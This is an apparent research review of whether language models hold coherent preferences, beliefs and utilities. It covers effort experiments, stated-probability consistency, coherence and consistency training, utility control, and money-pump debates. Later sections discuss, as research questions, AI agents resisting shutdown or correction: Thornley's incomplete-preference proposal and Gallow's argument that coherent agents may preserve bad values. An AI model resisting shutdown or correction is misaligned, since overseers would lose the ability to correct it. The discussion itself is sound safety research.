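Ackerman's post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, mentions one exception. When the rewards were policies and the gaps in utility were largest, texts written for the preferred reward did win more often. The models seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked low, rather than better texts for policies they ranked high. Disliked outcomes might therefore affect the work even if liked ones don't, although this exception could also be due to chance.

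According to the post, the pair looked for writing tasks where a strong request for effort helped, because such a request had not improved models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The 76.8% figure therefore shows that the judges can detect better work on these tasks, but not how much such requests help in general.

Unlike a reward, a request for effort also indicates what kind of text the user wants. The requests made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and led the models to use rarer words. These changes may be ordinary instruction-following, so the comparison doesn't show that anything motivates the models the way a goal motivates a person.

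Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences had small and inconsistent effects on their accuracy. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test, after being told that correct answers would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models showed no clear relationship between preference and accuracy. One was less accurate for recipients it preferred, although this result was clear in only one of two sets of questions. The other two were more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Zhou and Ackerman's test could easily miss an effect this small, so the two studies don't conflict.

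The same researchers also gave the models tools such as a web search and a programming environment. The models attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Success would benefit either one of the model's five most preferred recipients or one of its five least preferred. No model's success rate differed clearly between the two groups, but smaller differences could have been missed. Each model made 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If about half the attempts succeeded and each was independent, a difference would stand out only if it was at least 4 percentage points on GAIA or 7 on Cybench.

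Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects. Training models to be helpful may lead them to do good work regardless of who benefits. If so, preferences could matter more in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text rather than goals.

### Could the models be motivated without showing it?

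The expected value of working harder depends on three quantities:

Value of extra effort = increase in the chance of winning × chance that the sponsor pays × utility gained if the sponsor pays

If a model assigns only a 1% probability to the sponsor paying, the reward's expected value is a hundredth of the amount promised. A reader of Ackerman's post objected that models can probably tell that the competition is fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. He added that the models' written reasoning rarely contained doubts about the scenario and much more often treated it as real.

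The reply about harmful outcomes is weak, because a model can react to a harmful request without believing it. For example, one outcome was research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and a model trained to avoid such topics might write a worse text just because the prompt mentions them. The evidence from written reasoning is better, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. A more direct test would be to ask each model how likely the sponsor is to pay, then check whether rewards affect it more when it considers payment likely.

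An agent that doesn't mind effort should do its best for any outcome it values. It would work equally well to save people or pandas, even if it cared much more about the people. But this explanation doesn't fit the models' response to requests for effort. Both prompts in that comparison offered funding for a children's hospital, and the models still improved when asked to try harder, so they were evidently not already doing their best for a good cause.

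Preferences could affect which task a model picks, or whether it refuses, without affecting how well it does a task it has accepted. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests 20 models from ten providers by having them choose between tasks, some of which require them to act as agents, and then perform the one they choose. The models picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks.

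These choices affect the model's later work, unlike a choice between two descriptions of the world. But the prompt still asks the model to choose, so a model might express a preference when asked and never act on it otherwise.

### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decision, the two should be consistent even when the model gives them in separate sessions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on medical diagnosis. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In another session, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

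The main test, called sufficiency, checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the illness that the decision reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In separate sessions, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients. If the stated probability contains all the information behind the diagnoses, about 30% of those 40 patients, or 12, should be ill. If 18 are ill, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out.

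The test does not require knowing how heavily the model weighs a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. If two patients have the same probability of illness, the model has the same reasons to act for both, however it weighs those errors.

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted which patients were ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5, and 15% for Llama. The average reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever in children (2%).

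A model can fail without hiding what it believes. It might round both 27% and 33% to 30%, so that its decisions differ between patients for whom it states the same probability. It could also judge the same patient slightly differently in separate sessions, with each judgement containing some information that the other lacks. These explanations are less troubling than deception, but they still mean that the stated probability doesn't fully explain the decision.

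Another test checks whether a model shifts towards actions that are better when the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly did this, and six were consistent with a weaker version of the test, in which decisions may also stay the same. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

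These tests do not measure whether a model's probabilities obey the probability axioms. Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability, and the models usually broke it by much more than a simple statistical program did. Models whose probabilities explained their decisions well did not necessarily do well on this check.

### Can a model describe the trade-offs it makes?

Decisions also depend on how costly a model considers each kind of error. Let p be the probability of illness. The expected costs are:

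- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed diagnosis
- deferring: a fixed cost

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, the average penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At a 60% chance, the average penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, and diagnosing becomes the best choice.

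Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, worked backward from the decisions and stated probabilities of the same four models to find the costs that best explained them. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, gave the decision the model actually made:

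| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models' reports of how much worse a missed diagnosis was than a false alarm were poor guides to their decisions, and often exaggerated the difference. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar mismatches, including two 2025 studies in which models' choices differed greatly from their stated values.

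The inferred costs did better partly because the researchers fitted them to these decisions. Some of the matches may also show little about how the models weigh errors. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferring would explain that whatever probabilities they stated.

Putting models' own probabilities in the prompt made their decisions much more consistent, but it also made them defer less often, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. The near-perfect match for GPT-5 with high reasoning therefore shows that it can use a probability given in the prompt, but not that the same probability guided its decisions when the prompt left it out.

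### Do agents behave differently?

An agent that acts over many steps has more ways to pursue an outcome than a model that writes one essay. It can gather information, give up something now for a later gain, or choose what to work on next. But a mismatch between its preferences and its actions is harder to interpret, because poor planning could also cause it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with games that last several rounds. The researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers to a separate set of questions, then used those preferences to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. They compared predicted and actual results for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between the two payoffs, and the environment. The predictions were most consistently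 wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environmental result varied with the game and the model. Preferences measured in one setting therefore predicted behaviour poorly in another, even when models did not have to plan ahead.

A failure to act on a preference can also come from a mistaken belief. Suppose an agent in a maze seems to prefer the left exit but walks right. It may have lost track of where it is, it may not prefer the left exit, or it may know where it is and prefer the left exit but still pick the wrong move. To separate these explanations, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a simple grid world where the researchers know the best action at every point. They estimate the agent's beliefs from its internal activations and its reports, and infer its preferences from its behaviour. They also alter its written reasoning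 and activations to test whether a belief or preference affects the action or only accompanies it.

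## Can coherence be trained, and can a model's utilities be changed?

Making a model's answers coherent is a different aim from changing what the model prefers. Suppose a model prefers a clinic to a school, a school to a park, and a park to a clinic. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, so coherence alone doesn't determine which project should rank first. Reversing a perfectly coherent ranking would reverse every preference in it and leave the model just as coherent.

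### Repairing answers afterwards

The easiest approach is to correct a model's answers without changing the model. Andrews describes a 2025 paper in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper try to protect language models from Dutch books and money pumps by processing their outputs before anyone relies on them.

For probabilities, one such repair replaces a model's answers with the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model from 2024, with 206 groups of related statements about real facts. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% in groups that contained a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% in groups that contained the same statement phrased in two ways.

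Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones always improves the total Brier score, but it can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives a true statement 55% in one wording and 35% in another, and the correction changes both to 45%. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but both probabilities are now below 50%, so the number of correct answers falls from one to zero.

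### Training on outcomes

Further training can change the answers a model gives in the first place. In an early example that Andrews also describes, Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. Their models had learned from synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on real events instead. Starting from about 248,000 news articles, they used one language model to write forecasting questions and another to filter them and remove hints. This left 52,183 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They then trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model gave a short answer and a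 probability q that the answer was correct, and part of its reward was a version of the Brier score:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was correct
- −q² if it was wrong

If the answer has a chance c of being correct, the expected score is 2cq − q². This is highest when q equals c, so the model does best by stating its honest probability. The other part of the reward was a bonus for a correct answer, which doesn't depend on q and so doesn't change the best q. Both parts were necessary, because rewarding only correct answers harmed calibration, and rewarding only the Brier-type score made the model explore too little on hard questions. This may be because, with that score alone, doubling the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% raises the best expected score by only 0.0075.

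Chandak and colleagues report large gains in consistency on long-term forecasts, measured with the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues. Andrews notes that arbitrage violations fell although the reward never compared one answer with another. This may be because the true chances of events are coherent, so probabilities that move closer to them tend to become more coherent too. A less interesting possibility is that training moved the model's probabilities towards 50%. Gains on the conditional checks would help rule this out, because answering 50% to everything fails them.

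### Penalising incoherence directly

Andrews proposes putting coherence into the training objective. A program generates events with known logical relations and describes them to the model in several wordings. It then collects the model's probabilities and uses the arbitrage profit as a penalty. A second model could search for new problems on which the first one fails. For choices, the penalty would be 1 minus either the efficiency index or the similar index for the Echenique–Saito condition.

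With randomly drawn prices, all three penalties are zero exactly when the answers are coherent. They also change gradually as the answers change, so training can reward a small improvement. By contrast, the amount of money a trader could extract from a set of choices can jump after a tiny change in one choice. Andrews did not train a model with any of these penalties. He stresses that they can only supplement other training signals, because a perfectly coherent model may have terrible beliefs and goals.

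Dragonevskiy did run such training. His full objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

Loss = error on known facts + λ × arbitrage profit + μ × (p − t)²

The numbers λ and μ set the weight of the second and third parts. The arbitrage profit comes from pairs of related answers:

- |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2 for a statement and its negation
- |p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2 for the same statement in two question formats

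In the last part of the objective, p is the model's probability for a statement in one of these pairs, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Without this part, useless answers can remove the penalty as well as good ones. Suppose a model gives a true statement 80% and its negation 40%:

| Probability of the true statement | Probability of its negation | Arbitrage profit | Average squared error |
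|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.81 |

The last three rows are equally good by the arbitrage penalty, but only the first of them is an improvement.

When Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5 1.5B without the last part of the objective, two of the four runs collapsed and produced both kinds of useless answer. Some probabilities were close to 50%, while others were extreme and agreed with one another but no longer tracked the truth. The objective still included the error on known facts, but an accuracy signal on separate questions was evidently not enough, so he added one for the statements in the pairs.

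| Training | Arbitrage profit, negation | Arbitrage profit, two formats | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and arbitrage penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| All three parts | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

The third row comes from the earlier experiment, in which models trained only on facts scored 86.2% and 95.0% on the two accuracy tests. With all three parts, eight of ten runs avoided collapse. The added accuracy term may not be the only reason, because Dragonevskiy also began saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the version that did best on a validation set. Some runs may have avoided collapse because this process discarded their collapsed versions.

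He also trained models with the accuracy term but no arbitrage penalty. Arbitrage profit on negation fell to 0.118, less than half that of models trained only on facts, but profit across formats was 0.137, no better than with facts alone, so the arbitrage penalty caused the improvement across formats. Training on facts alone greatly improved accuracy but did not make the model more coherent. Training on outcomes may therefore reduce incoherence in some settings and not in others.

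The approach partly worked on other models. In six runs on Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters), the average profit on negation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and accuracy on facts was higher than without the penalty. With Qwen2.5 7B, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Four more runs with a smaller λ or a larger μ did not collapse, which suggests that λ and μ need adjusting for each model. All these experiments used statements built from templates and took probabilities from the first token of the answer, so they don't show whether the gains would extend to ordinary questions or to models that reason before answering.

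### Consistency across prompts

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this kind of training in *Position*. Standard methods score each answer separately, so they can miss inconsistencies between answers. For example, a model might agree with one user that the flavouring MSG is safe and with another that it is harmful, and each reply may seem acceptable alone. They propose scoring groups of related answers with a consistency function, which could require the same answer to rephrased questions or logically compatible answers to different ones.

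The function can be used in training as a strict constraint, as a penalty added to an ordinary objective, or to set a target, in which case the program finds the nearest set of answers that satisfies the rule and trains the model towards it. Pres and colleagues argue that existing models could judge whether two answers agree, because this is much easier than writing a good answer. They acknowledge that a model might become overcautious to avoid contradicting itself, and they recommend either combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Training for consistency could also make a model too rigid when the right answer depends on context.

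*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives a general form of the objective, which measures only the distance between a model's outputs for related prompts.

 The 2026 paper's formula contains no correct answers, so a model that gives the same wrong reply to every wording gets a perfect score.

Training can also make a model's descriptions of itself match its behavior more closely. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, the training also included the bias. They then rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips on 40 of the other coins. On the remaining ten, the R² between stated biases and flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true biases of the same 40 coins reached 0.62.

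The second stage changed only the stated biases, not the flips. If both could change, the model could get the highest possible score by generating only heads and stating that every coin always lands heads.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters even more when the answers involve values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B stated that it would not produce discriminatory content, but then agreed to argue for ignoring non-Western thinkers. It could become consistent either by loosening its stated rule or by refusing the request. When Pres and colleagues trained the stated rules, another model's success at predicting refusals from those rules rose from 36% to 92%, but the trained model treated requests as it had before. When they trained the behaviour instead, the failure rate on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial rise in refusals of harmless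 requests.

### The citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences directly, using what they call utility control. This is training that aims to change a model's fitted utilities, not only particular answers. Their target was the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who represent the public, which they simulated with a language model.

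Each question used six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with details such as age, occupation, income and state. Llama 3.3 70B played each person and chose between two outcomes. If four of the six chose option A, the target probability for A was 4/6, or 67%.

The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, so this procedure is closer to a small opinion poll than to an assembly. They also weren't a neutral sample of American opinion, because the researchers made each one a Democrat or a Republican at random, whatever the rest of the profile suggested, and included no independents. The researchers also told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which probably moved the target to the right.

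Six votes also give a noisy target. If 60% of all simulated citizens would favour an outcome, a group of six will vote against it 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce these probabilities. Let p be the share of citizens who chose A, and let P(A) and P(B) be the model's token probabilities for the two answers. The loss for one question is:

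−p × ln P(A) − (1 − p) × ln P(B)

This is lowest when P(A) equals p. If p is 67%, the loss is 0.64 when the model gives A a probability of 67%, and 1.03 when it gives A 95%. The training therefore teaches the model how divided the citizens are as well as which option most of them prefer. A second term penalises changes in the model's activations on ordinary instructions and replies, to preserve its other abilities:

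Σ over layers of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is a layer's activations during training and h₀ is the same layer's activations in the original model. The researchers also froze the final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities.

The dataset had 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, with 10,196 questions for training and the rest for testing. Training raised the model's agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens from 73.2% to 90.6% on the test questions, cutting disagreements by about two-thirds.

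### Did the training change values or answers?

The test questions used new pairs of outcomes, but the model had probably seen the outcomes in training. With 10,196 training questions about 373 outcomes, each outcome would appear in about 55 questions on average. A model could learn roughly where each outcome ranks and then answer new pairs correctly, without learning anything that applies to other outcomes. The test also used the same kind of forced choice as the training.

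Mazeika and colleagues also report that, after training, the model's utilities for US policies moved away from the cluster of other language models on a chart of political views, which they describe as a visible reduction in political bias. But they again measured these utilities with forced choices, and they used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate both the citizens who set the target and the politicians on the chart.

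On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the share of answers that matched the model's highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The researchers conclude that the model still mostly uses its utilities in the same way. The drop could also mean that the forced choices changed more than the free answers. The best test would be questions where the old and new utilities favour different options. If the model's free answers follow the new utilities there, the change has spread beyond forced choices.

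Stronger evidence would come from testing the retrained model on outcomes that were absent from training, and on tasks that don't ask it to compare two outcomes. Researchers could check whether its donation advice, refusals, or choices between lotteries change as its new utilities predict. Effort would be a poor test, because preferred rewards made no clear difference to writing quality even in models that had not undergone utility control.

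Representation engineering, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest as a future method of utility control, could also provide evidence from inside the model. In one form of it, a researcher finds a pattern of activations that accompanies some property, then strengthens or weakens it while the model runs. If strengthening the pattern for high utility made a model choose an outcome more often, and also recommend it more often in free text, that would suggest that one internal quantity affects both. If it changed only the choice between "A" and "B", the pattern would more likely reflect the answer format.

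### Steering with instructions

A user can also try to change a model's trade-offs without training by stating the desired ones in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested this with the four models and four diagnosis tasks from their earlier work. They told each model how bad to consider a false alarm, a missed diagnosis and a deferred decision, then used their earlier method to infer from its new decisions how bad it considered each one.

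Yamin and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to measure how far a model moved towards the requested trade-off between errors. Suppose a model's original decisions imply that a missed diagnosis is 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and the user asks for a ratio of 4. A new ratio of 8 is then halfway to the target. They counted 80% to 120% of the way as on target, which here means a ratio between about 3 and 5.3.

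The models usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to hit the target, but it moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved in the wrong direction in 25.0% of settings and was the most likely of the four to move too little. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to move too far, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

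Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction should improve the decisions, as measured by the user's costs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement when they assumed the model had fully adopted those costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from the new decisions. The researchers conclude that most of the shortfall came from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly. But the second correlation should be high anyway, because they inferred those costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

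Changing a model's information can also change its apparent preferences. Including the true probability of illness in the prompt made the models defer less often, as including their own probabilities had. Predictions that allowed only the probability to change correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement, while predictions that also allowed the apparent preferences to change correlated at 0.75. A developer who corrects a model's probabilities therefore can't assume that its preferences will stay the same.

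## Is a more coherent model a better or safer one?

The usual argument for coherent preferences is that other people can exploit an agent without them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the most thorough defence of this argument. One of his examples is a professor who could have any of three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
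- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step down in rank brings only a little more money. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract:

| Trade | Professor gives up | Professor receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract A and $20 | Contract C | $20 |
| 2 | Contract C and $20 | Contract B | $40 |
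| 3 | Contract B and $20 | Contract A | $60 |

The professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over.

### What the money pump requires

This money pump works only if the professor is willing to pay at every step. Someone could prefer C to A but refuse to pay anything to swap A for C. Gustafsson replies that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so they should be willing to pay some price for it, perhaps a cent.

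The pump also fails if the professor looks ahead, knowing all the offers in advance and that refusing one ends the trading. After two trades, the professor would pay for A, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A and $60 poorer. The professor considers that worse than stopping at C and $20 poorer, so they make only the first trade and leave with a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

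Gustafsson changes the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. The professor starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

At the third offer, the professor would take C. The professor prefers B to C, and so would accept the second offer and get B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. The professor prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, and so pays $20 for A, a contract the professor could have kept for free by refusing every offer. A longer series of offers on the same pattern can cost more than $1 million.

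This version still assumes that the professor chooses only by comparing what is available now, without regard to earlier choices or plans. Gustafsson also aims to show only that such preferences are irrational, not that they are likely to cause harm. He finds no full money pump for continuity, because an agent that violates it might pay a cent to avoid any risk of death, however small, but gets something in return.

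### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid the loss?

Some writers on AI safety claim that theorems show any advanced AI will maximise expected utility, since otherwise it would waste resources. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that none of the theorems they cite shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

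Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that an English summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption. He and Thornley eventually agreed on the mathematics. Shah also agreed that coherence alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because someone must first show that the AI will have goals.

Without such a theorem, the case for completeness depends on a money-pump argument. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against a wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change that. A trader offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and $1. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and lose $1.

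Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent has given up the egg, so it won't accept the egg minus $1 and keeps the album. He shows that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences if it knows the offers in advance, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. The policy could require choosing the worse of two remaining options only if both were worse than an option the agent had turned down earlier, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken that earlier option.

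Gustafsson's book contains a harder case for such agents. The agent starts with the egg, and accepting any offer again ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and $1 for the album.

Gustafsson argues that an agent shouldn't continue if doing so might leave it with something worse than it can have now and can't lead to anything it prefers. At the fourth offer, the agent might pay $1 for the album, so it should take the free album at the third. At the second offer, it therefore chooses between paying $2 for the egg and getting the album for free. It can't rank these options, so it might pay the $2. It should therefore pay $1 at the first offer, even though it could have kept the egg for free.

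Thornley's policy avoids this loss too. Under it, an agent that has refused the free album won't pay $1 for it later, so it can refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson objects that the free album is no longer available at the fourth offer. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus $1, so he sees nothing irrational in paying $1 for the album. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that for AI it matters whether an agent can stick to a plan, not whether doing so is rational.

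Both could be right, because Gustafsson is describing an ideally rational agent and Thornley is describing one that people might build. But the policy requires a memory of past offers. A language model that answers in separate sessions lacks this memory unless its developers provide it, so it could give up the egg in one session and buy it back at a loss in the next. The policy also doesn't protect the professor, whose preferences are cyclical. Gustafsson's argument against such cycles doesn't assume that preferences are complete.

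### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a different reply to Thornley. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to more complete ones. Their example is two people who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Together, they act like one agent with incomplete preferences:

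| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only changes on offer, they can't move from mushroom to pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes and the two changes happen equally often, each person gains 2 from one change and loses 1 from the other. If one change comes up more often, they can waive the vetoes at random, with probabilities that keep the total amount of anchovy the same.

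Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some weaknesses in the argument. David and John think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, and they need to agree on how likely each offer is.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, blames the loss on the veto rule instead of the incomplete preferences. Under his alternative, an agent may choose any plan unless it prefers the result of another available plan. If it knew both changes were coming, it wouldn't plan to stay with mushroom, because it could get pepperoni, which it prefers, by way of anchovy. Petersen proves that agents following his rule avoid such losses, even under uncertainty, if their preferences contain no cycles.

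In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that once the agent picks a plan, it will act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the choice doesn't reveal a lasting preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

This dispute matters for safety because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. His proposed agent has a preference between two possible futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips would prefer ten paperclips to five if it will run for a day either way, but it would have no preference between five paperclips in a day and a thousand in a year. It therefore has no reason to spend resources on preventing its shutdown.

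Complete preferences make this kind of neutrality fragile. An agent with complete preferences can be neutral between a short run and a long one only if they are exactly tied, and adding one paperclip to the longer run would break the tie. Thornley and colleagues have trained reinforcement learning agents to have incomplete preferences of this kind, but those agents are far simpler than language models.

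### Which violations might be reasonable?

People also defend some violations of independence. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on drawing red than on drawing black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. One defence is that people are sensibly choosing the bets whose chances they know, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

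Some weaker theories allow such choices by dropping completeness. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows how to replace the single probability distribution and utility function of expected utility theory with a set of such pairs. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every pair in the set. In Ellsberg's example, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a $100 bet on black has an expected value between $0 and $67, compared with $33 for red. The agent has no preference between these bets, or between the other two, so it may choose as most people do.

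Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that an agent has no settled preference when it isn't confident enough in the relevant beliefs given the stakes. It might rank two bets for $1 but not for $1 million.

Dropping completeness has drawbacks, however. It seems plausible that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible prize in the first to some possible prize in the second. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options.

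The Allais choices have a different defence, which is that certainty has a value of its own. Suppose an agent rates each gamble by averaging its expected prize with its worst possible prize:

| Option | Expected prize | Worst prize | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1/2 chance of $3 million | $1.5 million | $0 | $0.75 million |
| 2/3 chance of $1 million | $0.67 million | $0 | $0.33 million |
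| 1/3 chance of $3 million | $1 million | $0 | $0.5 million |

The agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is a 2/3 chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so the agent violates independence, even though it follows one clear rule throughout.

Gustafsson describes a money pump for such agents too. Suppose the agent has a 1/3 chance of $3 million, in two stages. It has a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss, and it wins if the coin lands heads. It knows that if it reaches the toss, someone will offer it a sure $1 million instead, and that it will accept. The offer therefore turns its gamble into a 2/3 chance of $1 million. It values the original gamble at $0.5 million and the new one at $0.33 million, so it would pay up to about $167,000 in advance to prevent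 the offer, even though it could refuse it.

The agent could keep its money by firmly planning to refuse the offer, but it would then have to act against a strict preference when the offer came, which Thornley's policy never requires.

Another response is that getting nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than getting nothing in other circumstances. If so, the two outcomes are different, and the choices may not violate independence. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them. Without this limit, people could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail.

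If a user makes the Allais choices, an AI assistant must either violate the independence axiom as the user does or overrule the user. A perfectly coherent assistant may therefore be worse at doing what this user wants.

### Does coherence make a model safer?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If we can't predict its choice in one situation from its choice in a related one, we can't rely on it in new situations. Mazeika and colleagues worry that training gives models coherent values that nobody chose and that may conflict with human priorities. They argue that correcting a model's outputs may not be enough to control it as it becomes more autonomous. Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom even if its probabilities and utility function are both terrible.

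These claims are mostly compatible. Ajayi and colleagues treat coherence as necessary for trust, and Andrews denies only that it is sufficient for good behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues fear a model with coherent but unreasonable values, which Ajayi and colleagues wouldn't trust either. Mazeika and colleagues' solution also depends on coherence, because researchers can't inspect or adjust a model's utility function if no utility function fits its choices.

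If a model's values are already bad, coherence could make its harmful choices easier to predict from tests, but it could also make the model better at pursuing harmful goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. A coherent model with bad values might therefore be more inclined to resist correction. Coherence is more likely to help if developers can find and correct the bad values before the model can act on them.

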